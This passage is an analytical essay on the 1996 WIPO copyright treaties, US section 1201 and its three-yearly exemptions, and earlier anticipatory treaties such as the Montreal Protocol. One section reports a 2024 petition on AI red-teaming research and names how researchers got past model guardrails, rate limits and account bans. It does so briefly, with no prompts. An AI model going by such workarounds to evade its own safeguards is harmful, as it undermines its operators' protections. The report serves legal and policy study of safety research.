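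American courts had already applied the DMCA in this way. In January 2000 a federal court in Seattle barred the sale of Streambox VCR, a program that imitated a licensed media player to save copies of streams. The treaty's drafters had in mind something close to this, because a technical lock and the law together protected a service that delivered works on demand. But a streaming service's encryption cannot keep a song scarce when the same song is sold as an unlocked CD or download. The encryption mainly keeps the payment system working. In 2025, 837 million people had paid streaming accounts.

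### What people involved in the treaties concluded

Lehman assessed the treaties himself at the McGill conference. "Our Clinton administration policies didn't work out very well," he said, adding that attempts at copyright control had not been successful, according to Geist's *DMCA Architect Acknowledges Need For A New Approach*. He thought music was entering a "post-copyright" era in which governments and businesses that need music would pay for it as patrons once did. He also put much of the blame on record companies for failing to adapt to the online market in the mid-1990s. His admission carries weight because he was criticizing his own record. His forecast has held up less well, because record companies now earn most of their money from licensed streaming, which depends on copyright.

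Another critic came from the industry that had asked for the treaties. Graham Henderson led Music Canada, which lobbied for the large record companies in Canada. In 2012 he had praised the Canadian government for a law that would let it ratify the treaties (Geist, 2016). In *The Broken Promise of a Golden Age*, a speech to the Economic Club of Canada, Henderson (2016) called the people who set the rules well-intentioned and clever, "but the reality is that they were guessing". He noted that Napster, the iPod, YouTube and Spotify did not exist in 1996.

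Henderson's complaint was mainly about safe harbours and had little to do with locks. He argued that safe harbours had let services such as YouTube build huge audiences while paying very little for music. By his figures, Spotify returned $18 per user to the music industry in 2014, and YouTube returned $1. He called this a "value gap" and wanted governments to end what he regarded as a subsidy from artists to technology companies. His complaint is weak evidence that the treaties' drafters guessed wrong, because the safe harbours came from the American law of 1998, as Henderson himself said. He also spoke when worldwide music revenue was near its lowest, and it has more than doubled since.

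The head of WIPO was also critical. In *Copyright in the Digital Environment*, Gurry (2011) called the treaties a promising and very early start but described law as a "very rigid and blunt instrument" online. He said countries still had no coherent approach to illegal file sharing or the liability of intermediaries, and legislatures were leaving courts to make policy. He wanted legal music to be as easy to get as illegal music, and thought private systems could help. YouTube, for example, compared uploaded videos with a library of works and let the owner of a matching work remove the video or earn money from it, and about 90% of owners chose to earn money.

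Mihály Ficsor never accepted that the treaties had failed. He and other supporters defended the treaties' rules on digital locks, and could also argue that the treaties gave online markets a legal basis. A streaming service pays for a licence because offering songs without one is illegal. The making-available right explicitly covers such offers, and the WPPT extended it to performers and record producers, who in many countries had previously had only a right to payment when stations broadcast their recordings. IFPI today similarly describes exclusive rights, "backed by the power of refusal", as the basis of fair negotiation.

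Licensing is the best case for the treaties, at least outside the United States. The United States, the largest music market, had passed a law in 1995, before the Geneva conference, that gave owners of sound recordings control over on-demand digital transmissions. The reproduction right also covers the copies a service keeps on its servers, so licensing would have been possible without a new right, though probably messier and less uniform across countries.

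### Why revenue cannot settle the argument

The DMCA was in force both when music revenue fell after 1999 and when it recovered after 2014, so the law alone cannot explain why revenue fell and then rose, although critics of the treaties can cite the fall and defenders can cite the recovery. The ways people got music also changed over this period. Online stores let people buy one song instead of a whole album, and broadband made first piracy and then streaming easier. Smartphones later let most listeners carry a subscription service with them.

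A fair test of the treaties' effect would compare record companies' actual revenue with what they would have earned without the treaties, which nobody can observe. Countries that joined late offer only a rough substitute. Geist told the McGill conference that digital music sales were growing faster in Canada than in the United States or Europe, even though Canada had no law against breaking digital locks. That counts against the claim that such laws were essential. But fast growth is easier in a market that starts small, and Canadian stores mostly sold American recordings on terms that record companies had worked out elsewhere.

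Revenue also cannot show whether the treaties balanced authors' rights against the public interest. Total sales do not show how much of the money reached musicians or how the rules burdened others, such as researchers and repairers.

### The forecasts, one by one

The specific expectations behind the treaties are easier to judge than the treaties' overall effect. Some appear in the treaty articles, and others in the American White Paper or delegates' statements in Geneva.

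| Expectation in 1995–96 | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Networks would make illegal copying a serious threat | Right | Users shared billions of files a month by 2005 |
| People would fetch works on demand | Right, but the legal market came late | Japan expected rapid growth within five years; streaming passed half of world record revenue only around 2018 |
| Owners would control copying through locks backed by law | Wrong for CDs and downloads; partly right for streaming | Sellers dropped locks on downloads by 2009; subscription services still use them |
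| Owners would not put works online without strong protection | Wrong for music | Record companies licensed unlocked downloads while piracy was still widespread |
| Electronic labels would identify works and their terms of use | Partly right | Licensed services need standard data about songs, but YouTube finds unlicensed copies by comparing the recordings themselves |
| Disputes over liability would centre on companies that carry or store material | Partly right | Hosting became a lasting dispute, but the first big cases concerned indexes and software |
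| Ordinary listeners would supply one another | Missed | Listeners' own CD collections filled Napster |
| Listeners would pay a flat fee for nearly all recorded music | Missed | Subscriptions brought in 52% of world revenue in 2025 |

The drafters predicted what networks would make possible better than they predicted how people would use them, which depended on prices, convenience and what listeners thought was fair. India's delegate had doubted that anyone could predict the long-term effects, and he was right about the market. But he was too pessimistic about the making-available right, because its drafters did not need to know who would offer the songs or what listeners would pay.

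## Why the rules were hard to correct

The laws against breaking digital locks stayed in force after record companies stopped locking downloads. Changing these laws may be difficult because the WCT requires some protection for locks, American trade agreements require much more, and national statutes such as the DMCA have gained defenders.

### Changing the treaty

The WCT has no review date and no procedure for amending individual articles. Article 15 sets up an Assembly in which each member state has one vote, and the Assembly can call a diplomatic conference to revise the treaty. Any state that wanted the revised text would then have to ratify it. In almost thirty years, the members have never called such a conference.

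Article 22 forbids reservations, so a state cannot join the treaty and opt out of Article 11, the article on locks. It can leave the treaty, and under Article 23 its withdrawal takes effect one year after it notifies WIPO. But it would then lose the treaty's other benefits, including its authors' claim to control online delivery of their work in other member countries.

A new conference might be slow, judging by how long WIPO took to settle one question left over from 1996. The WPPT had excluded performances in films. Governments met in December 2000 to fill the gap and agreed on nineteen of twenty articles, but they could not agree on who should hold an actor's rights once the actor had signed with a producer, and the conference ended without a treaty. They adopted a treaty on film performances in Beijing in 2012, and it took effect in 2020.

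Most corrections to the rules on digital locks, however, would not need a conference. Article 11 of the WCT is loose enough to allow laws as mild as India's and New Zealand's, so a member that regrets a strict law can usually loosen it without breaching the treaty.

### Trade agreements that copied American law

American trade agreements leave countries much less room. In 2002 Congress instructed the government's trade negotiators to seek intellectual property rules similar to those in US law. Since 2000 the United States has signed about a dozen agreements with rules on digital locks, with partners including Singapore, Chile, Australia and South Korea. Most follow section 1201 closely. They require countries to ban both breaking access locks and supplying tools for breaking locks, and to treat both as wrongs separate from copyright infringement. They also list the permitted exceptions, which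 the WCT does not. Many also require the partner to join the WCT and the WPPT, so withdrawing from those treaties would break the trade agreement.

Australia had to change its law to comply with the trade agreement it signed with the United States in 2004. Its act of 2000 restricted the supply of lock-breaking devices but not their use, and allowed suppliers to sell them for certain lawful purposes. In October 2005 the High Court of Australia ruled in favour of Eddy Stevens, who had sold chips that let a Sony PlayStation run copied or imported games. The court held that Sony's system was not a technological measure under the act because it did not itself prevent copying. In 2006 Parliament passed the stricter law that the agreement required. It also banned breaking access locks, but did not cover locks that only stop people from playing films and games bought abroad.

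Some governments apparently accepted these rules as one of their concessions for access to the American market, rather than because they wanted them. In 2016, twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which included a detailed article on digital locks. After the United States withdrew in January 2017, the other eleven kept most of the agreement but suspended that article.

These trade agreements also bind the United States. The laws that Congress passes to approve them prevent them from overriding American statutes, so Congress can still loosen section 1201. A trading partner could then complain of a breach, though few would have much reason to object if Americans were freer to open digital locks. Opponents of reform can still cite the agreements as an obstacle.

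### How section 1201 gained new defenders

Congress can amend section 1201 by majority vote, so in principle it is much easier to change than any treaty. But the companies that benefit from it have had a strong interest in preventing changes. In 1998 these were mainly film, music and software companies. Manufacturers later joined them by locking the software in their products, as Chamberlain had done with its garage door openers. When farmers sought permission in 2015 to break the software locks on their tractors, the manufacturer John Deere opposed them, arguing that a buyer receives only an implied licence to use the software that runs the vehicle.

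The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on telecommunications and takes part in every review of the rules, found many such cases. Its *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) lists manufacturers that hinder repair by others, software vendors that resist research into flaws in their products, and media companies that try to silence critics. Few of these cases have much to do with piracy. But a company that earns money from repairs will defend the law as firmly as a film studio does, while each farmer or teacher who would gain from a looser law usually has too little at stake to lobby for it.

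Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced a bill in 2013 that would have punished people for breaking digital locks only if they did so to infringe copyright or help others infringe. It would also have required the President to seek changes to any trade agreements that conflicted with it. The bill never reached a vote.

### The three-yearly exemptions

Congress foresaw that the ban on breaking access locks might block lawful uses. It therefore told the Librarian of Congress to grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

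In the current round, anyone who wanted to obtain or keep an exemption had to file a petition by 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into classes, which it announced on 28 October. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence and legal arguments, opponents have until 22 February 2027 to respond, and supporters may reply by 22 March. In the previous round, the Office held hearings after this stage, and the Register consulted NTIA and sent the Librarian a recommendation. Exemptions from the current round will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so a person who petitioned in August 2026 must wait about fourteen months for an answer.

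The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explains in its latest final rule that petitioners must prove that the ban on breaking locks will more likely than not harm people's ability to make lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. The Register also weighs five factors, including the availability of works, the effect on teaching and research, and the effect on the market for the works. A petition for a valuable, lawful use can still fail if the petitioner cannot show that the ban is what prevents that use.

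An exemption covers only the act of breaking an access lock. The Librarian cannot lift the bans on supplying tools, so a farmer with an exemption is allowed to open the software in a tractor but may find that nobody can legally sell the program needed to do it. NTIA warned that most people who qualify for an exemption cannot use it without help from others, and that a lack of help can make an exemption "a de facto nullity". It concluded that the process may no longer adequately balance the interests of copyright owners and users.

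The number of exemptions has nevertheless grown. The Librarian granted two in 2000, for lists of websites blocked by filtering software and for works behind faulty locks. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen, including exemptions for film clips used in teaching, books for blind readers, phones, cars, tractors, medical devices and security research (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024). The Office has also simplified renewals since the 2018 round, so people don't have to prove the case for an existing exemption again unless someone raises a serious objection.

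New exemptions can still be very narrow. In the 2024 round, petitioners sought the right to break locks to repair commercial and industrial equipment in general, but got it only for equipment that prepares food in shops and restaurants, such as ice cream machines. An exemption can also lapse because nobody asks to keep it. In 2023, no one petitioned to renew the exemption that let people with physical disabilities break locks on video games so that they could play with alternative controllers. NTIA advised the Office to contact the people affected in such cases, since they may not know about the process or have the means to take part.

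### The phone-unlocking episode

The most visible failure of the process concerned mobile phones. American carriers commonly sold phones with software that tied them to one network. From 2006, the Librarian allowed owners to break this lock to change carriers. In October 2012, the Librarian decided that carriers were offering enough unlocked phones, and limited the exemption to phones bought before late January 2013. People who bought a phone after that date could be breaking the law if they unlocked it for another network, even if they had finished paying for it.

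More than 114,000 people signed a petition to the White House, which agreed with them in March 2013. NTIA had supported the exemption from the start. Congress passed a law to restore the exemption, and President Obama signed it on 1 August 2014, about eighteen months after the exemption had lapsed for new phones. The law also let owners ask someone else to unlock their phones.

Congress can therefore correct section 1201 when the harm is easy to understand and affects millions of people. But it made a very small change. It restored the 2010 exemption, left later rulemaking rounds to decide whether to renew it, and kept the general ban on tools. Most groups that need an exemption could never collect a hundred thousand signatures.

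### The petition to protect AI research

In the 2024 round, the Office considered generative AI, which nobody in Geneva had discussed. A petitioner named Weiss asked for permission to break locks on generative AI models to study their biases. The Hacking Policy Council, which represents companies that support security research, joined the request, as did the security company HackerOne and a group of academics. They widened it to cover all good-faith research on "trustworthiness", including tests for discrimination and other harmful output. An exemption already protected security research, but they feared it would not cover, for example, testing whether a chatbot could be made to discriminate by race.

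According to the Register's recommendation, the researchers described three obstacles. Companies let people use their models only through accounts, which the companies can close. They also limit how many requests a user may send in a given time and use safeguards, often called guardrails, to block harmful output. Researchers got around these measures by opening new accounts, changing their IP addresses, or writing prompts that got a model to answer anyway. They said the risk of losing their accounts and the fear of lawsuits discouraged people from doing such work.

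The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research. NTIA supported an exemption but noted that several of the obstacles did not appear to fall under section 1201. It wanted the Copyright Office to say so explicitly if it agreed, because the uncertainty itself burdened researchers.

The opponents were an association of app developers, the bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. The disc licensors worried that the exemption would reach any disc player or television that contained AI. The copyright owners argued that an exemption was premature because AI was at an early stage and policymakers were still working on rules for it. They also argued that the companies' terms of service were the real obstacle, and that the Office could not release anyone from a contract.

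In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the petition, and the Librarian refused it. Perlmutter accepted that the research was important and found that it would probably not infringe copyright, because all four factors that American courts weigh in deciding fair use would favour the researchers. She recommended refusal because the evidence did not show that section 1201 was blocking the research. The evidence concerned online services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, whose owners can shut out a researcher whether or not section 1201 applies. A paper the researchers themselves had cited found that legal protection alone would not stop companies from suspending accounts. It also noted that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's models because researchers could download them and run them on their own computers.

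The Register then explained why none of the methods described seemed to count as breaking an access lock:

- **New accounts.** Most trial courts have held that a person who enters a valid password does not break a lock, even if the person had no permission to use it. Hacking the login system would be different.
- **Limits on requests.** A rate limit only makes the user wait and does not call for the information or process that defines an access lock. A researcher who spaces out requests is complying with it.
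- **Guardrails.** An almost endless variety of prompts gets through them in normal use, so they do not control access to a work. A cleverly worded prompt goes through the same system as any other prompt and disables nothing.

The evidence of harm was also thin. One team of researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment because the company suspended accounts after repeated attempts to get past its safeguards. An artist studying whether Midjourney copied protected images lost several accounts, but opened others and finished the project. Neither case showed that section 1201 had deterred anyone.

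The Register's reading of the statute is persuasive, and it helped the researchers by finding that common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed this finding. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* agreed that the ruling reduced legal risk but regretted that it gave less than the full protection requested. A court could still disagree with the Register, who stressed that the record was limited. The companies could also still close accounts and enforce their terms of service. The researchers had a real problem, but the office they took it to could only suspend the ban on circumventing access controls. The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act.

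### The current round and the courts

The Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions for the 2027 round. On 28 October 2026 it announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the exemptions without further evidence. The disputed one lets people break digital locks to repair medical devices. Three organisations opposed its renewal in the previous round, partly because they thought it undermined the Food and Drug Administration's safety rules. The Register renewed it then, reasoning that other agencies' rules are not a copyright matter. This time she found the opposition "meaningful", so repairers must make their case again as if for a new exemption. The repair exemption is one of ten classes now open for comment.

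The Copyright Office may change while it considers them. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to reorganise it, which could affect who grants exemptions. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objected in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that the bill's sponsors had presented a fundamental change as a technical one.

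People have also asked the courts to strike down section 1201. Matthew Green, a computer security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and the engineer Andrew Huang sued in 2016. They argued that the law violates the First Amendment because people often need to open a lock to study a work, criticise it or publish what they find, and that the exemption process amounts to a licensing system for speech. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown that the law restricts enough protected speech, relative to its legitimate uses, to be invalid as a whole. Someone whose own speech the law blocks may still bring a narrower case, but changing the general rule is left to Congress.

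### Corrections that succeeded

The clearest international correction is the Marrakesh Treaty, which governments adopted at a WIPO conference in June 2013. Blind people could read very few published books because few publishers produced them in braille, large print or audio. Charities that made such copies often could not send them abroad, since a copy that was legal in one country might infringe copyright in another. Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay proposed a treaty in 2009, using a text that the World Blind Union had prepared.

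Unlike most copyright agreements, the Marrakesh Treaty requires exceptions to copyright. Members must let blind people and the organisations that serve them make accessible copies, and must allow those copies to cross borders. Article 7 requires members to ensure that their laws against breaking digital locks do not stop blind readers from using these exceptions. The treaty took effect in September 2016, and more than ninety states and organisations have joined.

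Governments made this correction by adding a new treaty for one group of people, so they did not have to renegotiate the WCT of 1996. The group was small and had wide public sympathy, and meeting its needs cost publishers little because they had mostly not served these readers. Film companies lobbied to keep the exceptions narrow, and the treaty does not cover films. Even so, it came into force almost twenty years after the WCT was adopted. American law still relies partly on a temporary exemption to let blind readers open locked e-books, and the Copyright Office has urged Congress to make exemptions for accessibility permanent.

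Canada corrected its statute directly in November 2024, when two bills introduced by individual members of Parliament, one Liberal and one Conservative, became law. The first lets people break a digital lock to diagnose, maintain or repair a product. The second lets them do so to make a device work with other products, such as a tractor with another company's equipment. The laws were a considerable change of direction for Parliament, which in 2012 had passed some of the strictest rules on digital locks anywhere.

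But Canada's repair law does not legalise the sale of repair tools that break locks, the same gap that NTIA found in the American exemptions. Canada's trade commitments probably help explain this gap. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) lets a member add exceptions to the ban on breaking access locks if a legislative or administrative proceeding finds that the ban harms lawful uses, but it does not let members add such exceptions to the ban on tools.

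After the United States imposed new tariffs on Canadian goods in 2025, the Canadian writer Cory Doctorow went much further and argued that Canada should repeal its rules against breaking locks. In his view, Canada had accepted the rules in return for access to the American market, and the United States had broken that bargain. Canadian companies could then sell tools to unlock phones, tractors and games consoles around the world. Full repeal would breach both the WCT and the USMCA. If Canada legalised tools only for lawful purposes, it would breach only the USMCA, on most readings of Article 11 of the WCT.

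### Where the rigidity came from

The easiest way to apportion the blame is to take particular corrections and see which rules stand in their way.

| Correction | WCT | USMCA and similar agreements | US statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let people break locks for one lawful use, such as repair | Allowed | Allowed after a proceeding finds harm | The Librarian can allow it for three years; Congress can make it permanent |
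| Let people break locks for any lawful purpose | Allowed on a natural reading | Hard to reconcile with the list of exceptions | Only Congress can do it |
| Let companies sell tools for lawful purposes | Probably allowed, though Ficsor would disagree | Forbidden except for a few listed purposes | Only Congress can do it |
| End all legal protection for locks | Forbidden; a state would have to withdraw | Forbidden | Only Congress can do it |

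The WCT clearly forbids only the last of these, which few critics have sought. Trade agreements are the main legal obstacle for America's partners, as the Australian and Canadian laws show. In the United States, the main obstacle is the statute and the companies that defend it. Congress wrote most of the strict rules itself, and American negotiators then put them into the trade agreements. Pamela Samuelson was right in 1996 that the rules would be hard to undo, but she expected the treaty to be the cause, and the national laws and trade agreements based on it have mattered more.

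The treaty is partly responsible. It gave the Clinton administration a second chance to pass a ban that had stalled in Congress, and it gave American negotiators an accepted principle to base stricter demands on. The United States might have pursued the same rules through trade agreements anyway, so it is hard to say how much difference the treaty made.

Defenders of the rules would reply that they are meant to be hard to change. A film company that licenses its catalogue to a streaming service for several years wants to know that the ban on tools for copying streams will outlast the contract. Legislators may also be tempted to weaken authors' rights once the works exist, because users have more votes than authors. A treaty makes the original promise to protect those rights more believable. In the dispute over AI research, opponents argued that broad exemptions would undermine the DMCA's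 incentives for creators. In a 2017 study, the Copyright Office similarly found the basic structure of section 1201 sound, though it recommended several additional permanent exemptions.

This argument is strong for the making-available right, because online services in many countries have built their licences on it. It is weaker for the rules on locks, because record companies gave up locked downloads while those rules were in force. The American system also gives much more stability to copyright owners, whose protection is permanent, than to people who depend on an exemption. They have to invest in equipment and training without knowing whether their work will be legal three years later. A company that repairs hospital scanners under the disputed exemption, for example, can rely on it only until October 2027.

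## Other agreements made before the harm

The history of the copyright treaties might owe more to the music business or American trade policy than to how early governments agreed on them. Governments have also made rules in advance for several weapons and environmental hazards, and comparing these cases helps check whether the timing mattered.

| Agreement | What governments foresaw | What they gave up | Who could check compliance | How the text could change | What happened |
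|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Bombing from the air | Aerial bombing in wars with other members, for five years | Nobody | Renewal after it expired | Lapsed in 1905; several major powers refused the 1907 renewal |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit; national claims to the Moon | Both | Visitors to bases on the Moon; nobody for satellites | Amendments bind only states that accept them | No known nuclear weapon in orbit |
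| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Artificial storms, droughts or earthquakes as weapons | Hostile uses with large effects | Experts or the UN Security Council, after a complaint | Amendments bind only states that accept them | No member has complained |
| Seabed mining rules, 1982 | A rush for metals on the ocean floor | Mining without an international licence | A new international authority | Formal amendment, which governments bypassed | Rewritten in 1994; no commercial mining by 2025 |
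| Vienna Convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Damage to the ozone layer | Very little in 1985; half of CFC use in 1987 | A secretariat, using each country's own figures | A majority can tighten existing limits for everyone | Near-total phase-out of CFCs |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers built to blind soldiers | Using or transferring them | Nobody | Amendments bind only states that accept them | No known use on any scale |
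| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | Large-scale alteration of the sea to counter climate change | Ocean fertilisation, except for research | National permit offices | Members could add techniques to an annex | Not in force in 2026 |

### A ban with a five-year limit

Russia's programme for the first Hague Peace Conference included a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, but people were already speculating about future aircraft, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Balloons of the time drifted with the wind, so their crews could hardly aim a bomb.

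A committee at the conference first favoured a permanent ban. William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded it to limit the ban to five years. He argued that a future airship might strike a military target precisely and so shorten a battle, and that governments should not renounce such a weapon before they knew what it could do. The ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1)* covers balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", but the declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another.

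The declaration was in force from September 1900 to September 1905. China ratified it only in November 1904, according to *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Russia and Japan, both parties to it, fought a war during its last nineteen months. They did not bomb each other from the air, but neither had an aircraft suited to it.

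By 1907 the Wright brothers had flown and Count Zeppelin had built steerable airships. A second Hague conference that year offered the ban again, to last until the end of a third conference, which never met. France, Germany, Russia, Japan and Italy stayed out. Britain, which had refused in 1899, joined and deposited its ratification in November 1909, according to the FCDO's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910). Britain lagged behind its rivals in military aviation, which may explain the change. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya in 1911, and German airships bombed English towns from January 1915.

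The 1907 conference agreed to forbid the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means", and France and Germany both accepted that rule. Like the making-available right in the WCT, it described an effect rather than a device, so it applied to aircraft without amendment, although its neutral wording could not ensure that armies obeyed it.

### Three limits on weapons

The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. By then satellites had been flying for nine years and the United States had exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres up, but neither superpower had put one into orbit, and neither seemed keen to. A warhead in orbit costs more than one in a silo, is harder to control and passes over its target only at certain times. The treaty has no procedure for inspecting satellites, but the US Senate still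 approved it by 88 votes to none.

The Soviet Union used a gap in the wording to test and deploy a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. American officials accepted in 1967 that the tests did not breach the treaty. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit against satellites. Russia denied this, and then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

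The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention was less purely anticipatory, because American aircraft had seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to wash out enemy supply roads. The drafters were more worried about weapons nobody had built, such as ones that could cause earthquakes or tidal waves. The convention forbids the hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. Separate understandings, much like the agreed statements to the WIPO treaties, define "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months or about a season. Mexico objected that this threshold made smaller attacks look legitimate. The cloud seeding that prompted the talks might have fallen below the threshold.

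Of these agreements, the protocol on blinding lasers was adopted when the weapons were furthest along in development. By 1995 a Chinese arms company was advertising a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was close to producing a device of its own. The United States had resisted a ban for years but changed its policy in September 1995, and governments adopted the protocol in October.

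The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Jukka Liedes had rejected almost the same test for lock-breaking devices as too narrow, but the laser protocol's narrow scope helped secure agreement. Armies could keep the lasers they already used to measure distances and guide bombs, as well as lasers for disabling enemy optics, even if some soldiers lost their sight as a side effect.

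### Seabed rules that changed before mining began

Lumps of rock called nodules cover parts of the deep ocean floor and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In the 1970s, groups of Western companies tested ways to collect them, and one lifted several hundred tonnes from the Pacific in 1978. Governments expected a mining industry within years. Developing countries feared that a few rich states would take all the minerals, so the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea placed the international seabed under a new authority.

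The convention set exact rules for an industry that did not exist. A mining company would have to pay $1 million a year, offer the authority a second site for each one it wanted, and sell its technology on request to the authority's own mining company. The convention also limited total output, using a formula based on fifteen years of world nickel consumption. Fifteen years after commercial production began, a conference could change the system by a three-fourths majority, and the changes could eventually bind states that opposed them.

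The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries did not ratify. Metal prices then fell, and no mine opened. By late 1993 the convention had the sixty ratifications it needed, but nearly all came from developing countries, which could not pay for the authority or do the mining.

The UN Secretary-General had begun informal talks on the problem in 1990. In July 1994, the General Assembly adopted a second agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. It was nominally about carrying out the seabed rules, but it removed the output limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the conference's power to bind dissenters. Governments applied it provisionally from the day the convention took effect, without waiting for ratifications. Germany, Japan, France and Britain then joined, but the United States still has not.

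This is the clearest case of governments correcting an early agreement, in sharp contrast to the American law on digital locks. No company earned money under the 1982 rules, so no industry defended them. Developing countries lost only future benefits from mines that nobody was building. Governments made the correction partly because powerful states had stayed out, and staying out would not have worked for a small country with the same complaint. The correction did not permanently secure American support. In April 2025, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to Washington for permission to mine outside the treaty system.

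### What was known about ozone at each date

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts.

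The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries soon restricted CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community capped its capacity to produce CFCs. In the treaty talks that followed, each side wanted to impose its own measure on the other. They could not agree, and on 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention without limits on any chemical.

The Vienna Convention was a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), requires members to take "appropriate measures", do research and share information. They must control activities only "should it be found" that these damage the ozone layer or are likely to. The WCT's rule on film rental is similarly conditional, but it does not assign anyone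 to look for the harm. The Vienna Convention assigned a conference of its members to review the science and empowered it to adopt protocols.

Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. A resolution from the Vienna meeting had already allowed the UN's environment agency to start negotiating a protocol, so governments could respond at once, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

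When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, they knew that the ozone hole existed but not what caused it. Researchers were flying instruments through the hole that month, and two weeks after the signing they announced that chlorine was probably responsible. In March 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. The Vienna Convention was therefore anticipatory, while the Montreal Protocol came after visible damage to the ozone layer but before anyone had established the cause or measured any harm to people. Governments agreed to later cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals when scientists already understood the problem well.

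### How the Montreal Protocol worked

CFCs were also a large business by 1987. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show intense disputes between American agencies over the treaty in 1986 and 1987. But the Senate approved it unanimously, as Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, later told a Senate committee.

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), used each country's 1986 figures as the baseline. Countries had to hold their consumption of five CFCs at that level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of the baseline from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. For halons, which are gases used in fire extinguishers, the protocol required only a freeze. The cut to 50% would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the members,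 accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. Each chemical had a weight based on how much ozone it destroys. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with a weight of 1.0, and 100 tonnes of CFC-115, with a weight of 0.6, counted as producing 160 tonnes. It could meet its limit by cutting whichever chemical was easier to replace, so the negotiators did not have to guess which substitutes would succeed.

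Members also had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its own consumption. Countries that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers among the members. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person received ten extra years to comply.

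Article 2(9), on adjustments, was the most useful provision for correcting the limits. Expert panels had to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Members could then tighten the limits on any listed chemical, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority representing at least half of total consumption. The decision would bind every member, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice. The consumption requirement prevented a large group of small users from imposing cuts on the main users.

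Members used this power quickly. They adopted the first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, which took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They adopted a second set in Copenhagen in 1992 and a third in Vienna in December 1995, which took effect in August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). A later text of the protocol, in the University of Oslo's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets the limits at zero for halons from January 1994 and for the original CFCs from January 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and for developing countries' needs. The 1987 text would have allowed 80% of the old CFC level in 1996.

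Adding a new chemical took longer because it required an amendment, which countries had to ratify and which bound only those that did. The London meeting also adopted such an amendment, which took effect in August 1992, seventeen months after the adjustments. Members needed both methods partly because some substitutes for CFCs were also harmful. HCFCs still damaged ozone, and HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to phase down only in 2016.

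The ozone treaties are among the few that every country has ratified, as UNEP (2018) notes. Their success depended on good drafting, but also on the fact that a few large companies made most of the CFCs and could hope to profit from the replacements. DuPont, the largest, supported international limits from 1986. It also helped that scientists could check the figures countries reported by measuring the gases in the air.

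### An amendment that has stalled since 2013

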